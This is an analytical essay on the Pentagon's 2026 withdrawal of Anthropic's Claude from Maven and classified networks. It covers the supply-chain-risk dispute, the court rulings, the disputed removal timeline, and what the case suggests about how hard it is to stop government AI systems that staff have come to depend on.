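The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, removed Anthropic's Claude, an AI system that its users liked. The department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts, to supply Claude to intelligence and defense agencies. Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, and in July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract, as Military Times reported.

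Claude's most important use was inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage. They then had Claude and other language models help identify possible targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors, according to the same report. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

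Officers still decided what to strike, so Claude did not hold an AI mandate in the strict sense, but they could come to depend on its recommendations.

The Pentagon's leaders seem to have discovered their reliance on Claude by accident. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Pentagon officials took it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took the matter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Michael later described a "whoa moment" when leaders realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). At that point Claude was the only model cleared for classified work.

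### The order to stop

In the dispute that followed, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". In mid-February a senior official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models "are just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

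On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

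Meanwhile, the military used Claude to plan strikes on Iran. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that commanders had become very dependent on the system. According to the report, if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Hegseth declared an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately, yet he left Claude in place for months during a war. Perhaps he feared the model less than his finding implied. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. She also called the official record behind its actions "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the commanders' plan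 to hold on to Claude suggests that stopping at once would also have been more disruptive than anyone in charge would accept. On the day of the order, then, the government could not practically have ended the arrangement overnight, though it could have done so over six months.

### Warnings in March

Many people close to the work doubted that six months would be enough. One source told Reuters, for *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, that Palantir had built prompts and workflows for Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to change the model and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters, in comments Military Times carried on 19 March, that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times the deadline.

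The same article has one of the few accounts of people taking work back. An official said staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had done before. This was function withdrawal on a small scale, and it shows that people could still do some of the work. Nobody has published how much work staff took back, how well they did it or how long this lasted.

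Others avoided the order. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors were deciding whether to switch permanently to a rival or stop using Claude in a way that would let them return quickly. Users who expect a reversal have little reason to learn a replacement, which slows the removal and makes a reversal more attractive. A benefits agency that withdrew an AI system after a close vote could have the same problem with its staff.

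Smaller companies moved much faster. Within days of the ban, ten defense startups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They presumably had fewer workflows to rebuild, and a company that depends on defense contracts can't risk waiting for a settlement.

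### The official account and the sources who disputed it

On 8 June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

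Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate, and he did not explain what he was counting. The remaining 10% could have included the systems that were hardest to move. He was also defending a decision that Anthropic was challenging in court, and evidence that removal was difficult would not have helped the government's case.

The courts reached different conclusions because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. One covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Judge Lin set aside the designation under that law on 27 August. The other also refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that second law by two votes to one. The majority held that, whatever its motives, Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the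 government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

The appeals court also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude, which would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. The Pentagon had to order its contractors to find out and report how far they relied on Anthropic, so it evidently had no complete list of where the model was in use. Without such a list, an agency can't easily end the dangerous uses of an AI system while keeping the harmless ones.

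On 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's six-month deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They described Claude as part of Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the time the removal had taken showed that these systems "are not just plug and play".

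These accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, but they don't quite contradict it, because the BBC's sources did not clearly place Claude inside Maven in that final week. Some users may have reached the model by other routes, or Palantir may have changed the main system but been slower to update parts of it. Several sources were anonymous, and they included former officials and contractors who may have known the system only as it was earlier in the year. The officials, meanwhile, had reason to defend their deadline. The safest reading is that Claude left the Pentagon's classified work gradually between early summer and the beginning of October, and that outsiders can't tell when it left Maven.

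Later reports leave it unclear how well the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's models. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reported that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS in mid-October that the Pentagon no longer used the models and that the change had not hampered operations. Sankar had a commercial interest in saying so, because Palantir sells Maven. Twelve days later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they linked to on the struggle to remove Claude dated from March.

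On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", supply-chain activities or tasks that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is narrower than the October statement and would not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter for the whole government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may have to decide whether to let Claude back in.

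### Sixteen months to form, seven months to undo

Claude's role at the Pentagon developed over almost 16 months, from the partnership of November 2024 to the order of February 2026. Its removal took a little over seven months, counting to the statement of 5 October.

| System | Time in use before the decision to stop | Time needed to stop | Who did the work afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years and 4 months | Immediate for new debts based only on averaging | Staff, on a much smaller scale |
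| Ofqual's grading model | 4 days after results | Immediate | Teachers, whose grades already existed |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | 22 months | Immediate for new decisions, about 2 years to recheck old ones | Staff |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Almost 16 months | A little over 7 months | Other companies' AI models |

The system with the longest delay was the only one whose work passed to another machine. It was also the only one whose users needed the work done every day, in volumes the staff could not handle by hand.

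Seven months was much less than the 12 to 18 that Saunders had estimated. That estimate was for certifying a replacement on networks where the Pentagon decides what to certify, so an order from its leadership may have sped up the process. OpenAI and xAI had also agreed to classified work by early March. The lapse of Section 702 was similar in that warnings about stopping proved too pessimistic, at least at first. In both cases, what people feared losing was still running at the deadline.

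Nobody has published a measure of how much the change reduced speed or accuracy. One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government computers. But the official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which offered no way to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, and those limits would have slowed any model.

The 16 months are also a doubtful starting point. Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon has been handing its technical work to private companies since the late 1970s and has lost much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. On that view, Claude was the latest step in a process more than 40 years old. Maven began in 2017 with Google as the main partner. Google withdrew the following year after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over. The Pentagon has lost an important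 AI supplier for this work twice in eight years, and both times it gave the work to another company's AI.

Keeping Maven also made Claude easier to replace, because the data, the users and most of the procedures stayed in place. The Pentagon swapped one part of a modular system, where switching models is relatively easy. It has not tried to replace the platform. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development.

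### What the Pentagon would have faced without a rival model

If no other company had offered a usable model, the Pentagon would have had to return the work to people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, gives the best clue to how that would have gone. It reported that about 20 people using Maven could match targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

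At face value, those 20 people could do about 1% of the work by hand. At the training pace assumed earlier for a claims office, they would need a little over four years to get back to 2,000 people, about seven times as long as the Pentagon took to change models.

This comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. The study compares a unit tested in an exercise with a real war two decades earlier, and the Army has many trained officers outside that unit who could help. The Army could also attack fewer targets, whereas a benefits agency can't choose to process fewer claims. Most of the gain in the study came before Claude was part of Maven, so it reflects dependence on the whole platform. The Army would have lost less by withdrawing Claude alone and keeping Maven's older software.

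Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model. He wants every major supplier on the same terms so that the military has "redundancy". This should make the next replacement faster, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will have to find out whether the staff could work without any AI.

### Why the easy cases are the ones on record

The cancelled systems are a poor sample of government systems. Agencies generally cancelled them because they performed badly, broke the law or caused a scandal, often while they were still new. A system that works reasonably well for ten years while staff forget how to do the work by hand would never appear in a study of cancellations.

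Suppose agencies start 100 systems, each easy to stop for two years and extremely hard to stop after that, and someone notices faults in 30 of them within the two years. The agencies would cancel those 30 and keep the other 70. A researcher who collected the cancellations would find that every one had been easy, although the other 70 systems had become practically irrevocable. The researcher would collect the same 30 cases if systems never became harder to stop, so a list of cancellations can't show whether they do.

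Redden and her co-authors studied why agencies abandon automated systems, and their study answers that question well. Measuring how hard it is to stop a system would require data on the systems that agencies considered stopping but kept. Agencies also cancel some systems quietly by letting a contract run out without an announcement. Those cancellations would add to the 61, and they were probably easy too.

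The Pentagon's case is less affected by this selection, because the government removed a model that worked well and that many users wanted to keep. But it is a single case, and an unusual one, because the Pentagon has a very large budget, a chain of command and several of the world's leading AI companies competing for its business. A state unemployment agency that ordered the same change would have to wait for its contractor and its legislature, and its workers might be no more willing to give up their tools than the Pentagon's were.

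A faulty system can also be hard to remove. The Post Office still depends on Horizon, but the Australian government stopped the core of Robodebt in a day. This is mostly because Post Office branches have to keep accounts every day, whereas nobody needed the debt notices Robodebt issued. Benefit claims, like the accounts, cannot wait, because people go without money until someone decides. If an AI system that decided claims had a serious fault, reviewers might therefore want to stop it but be unable to.
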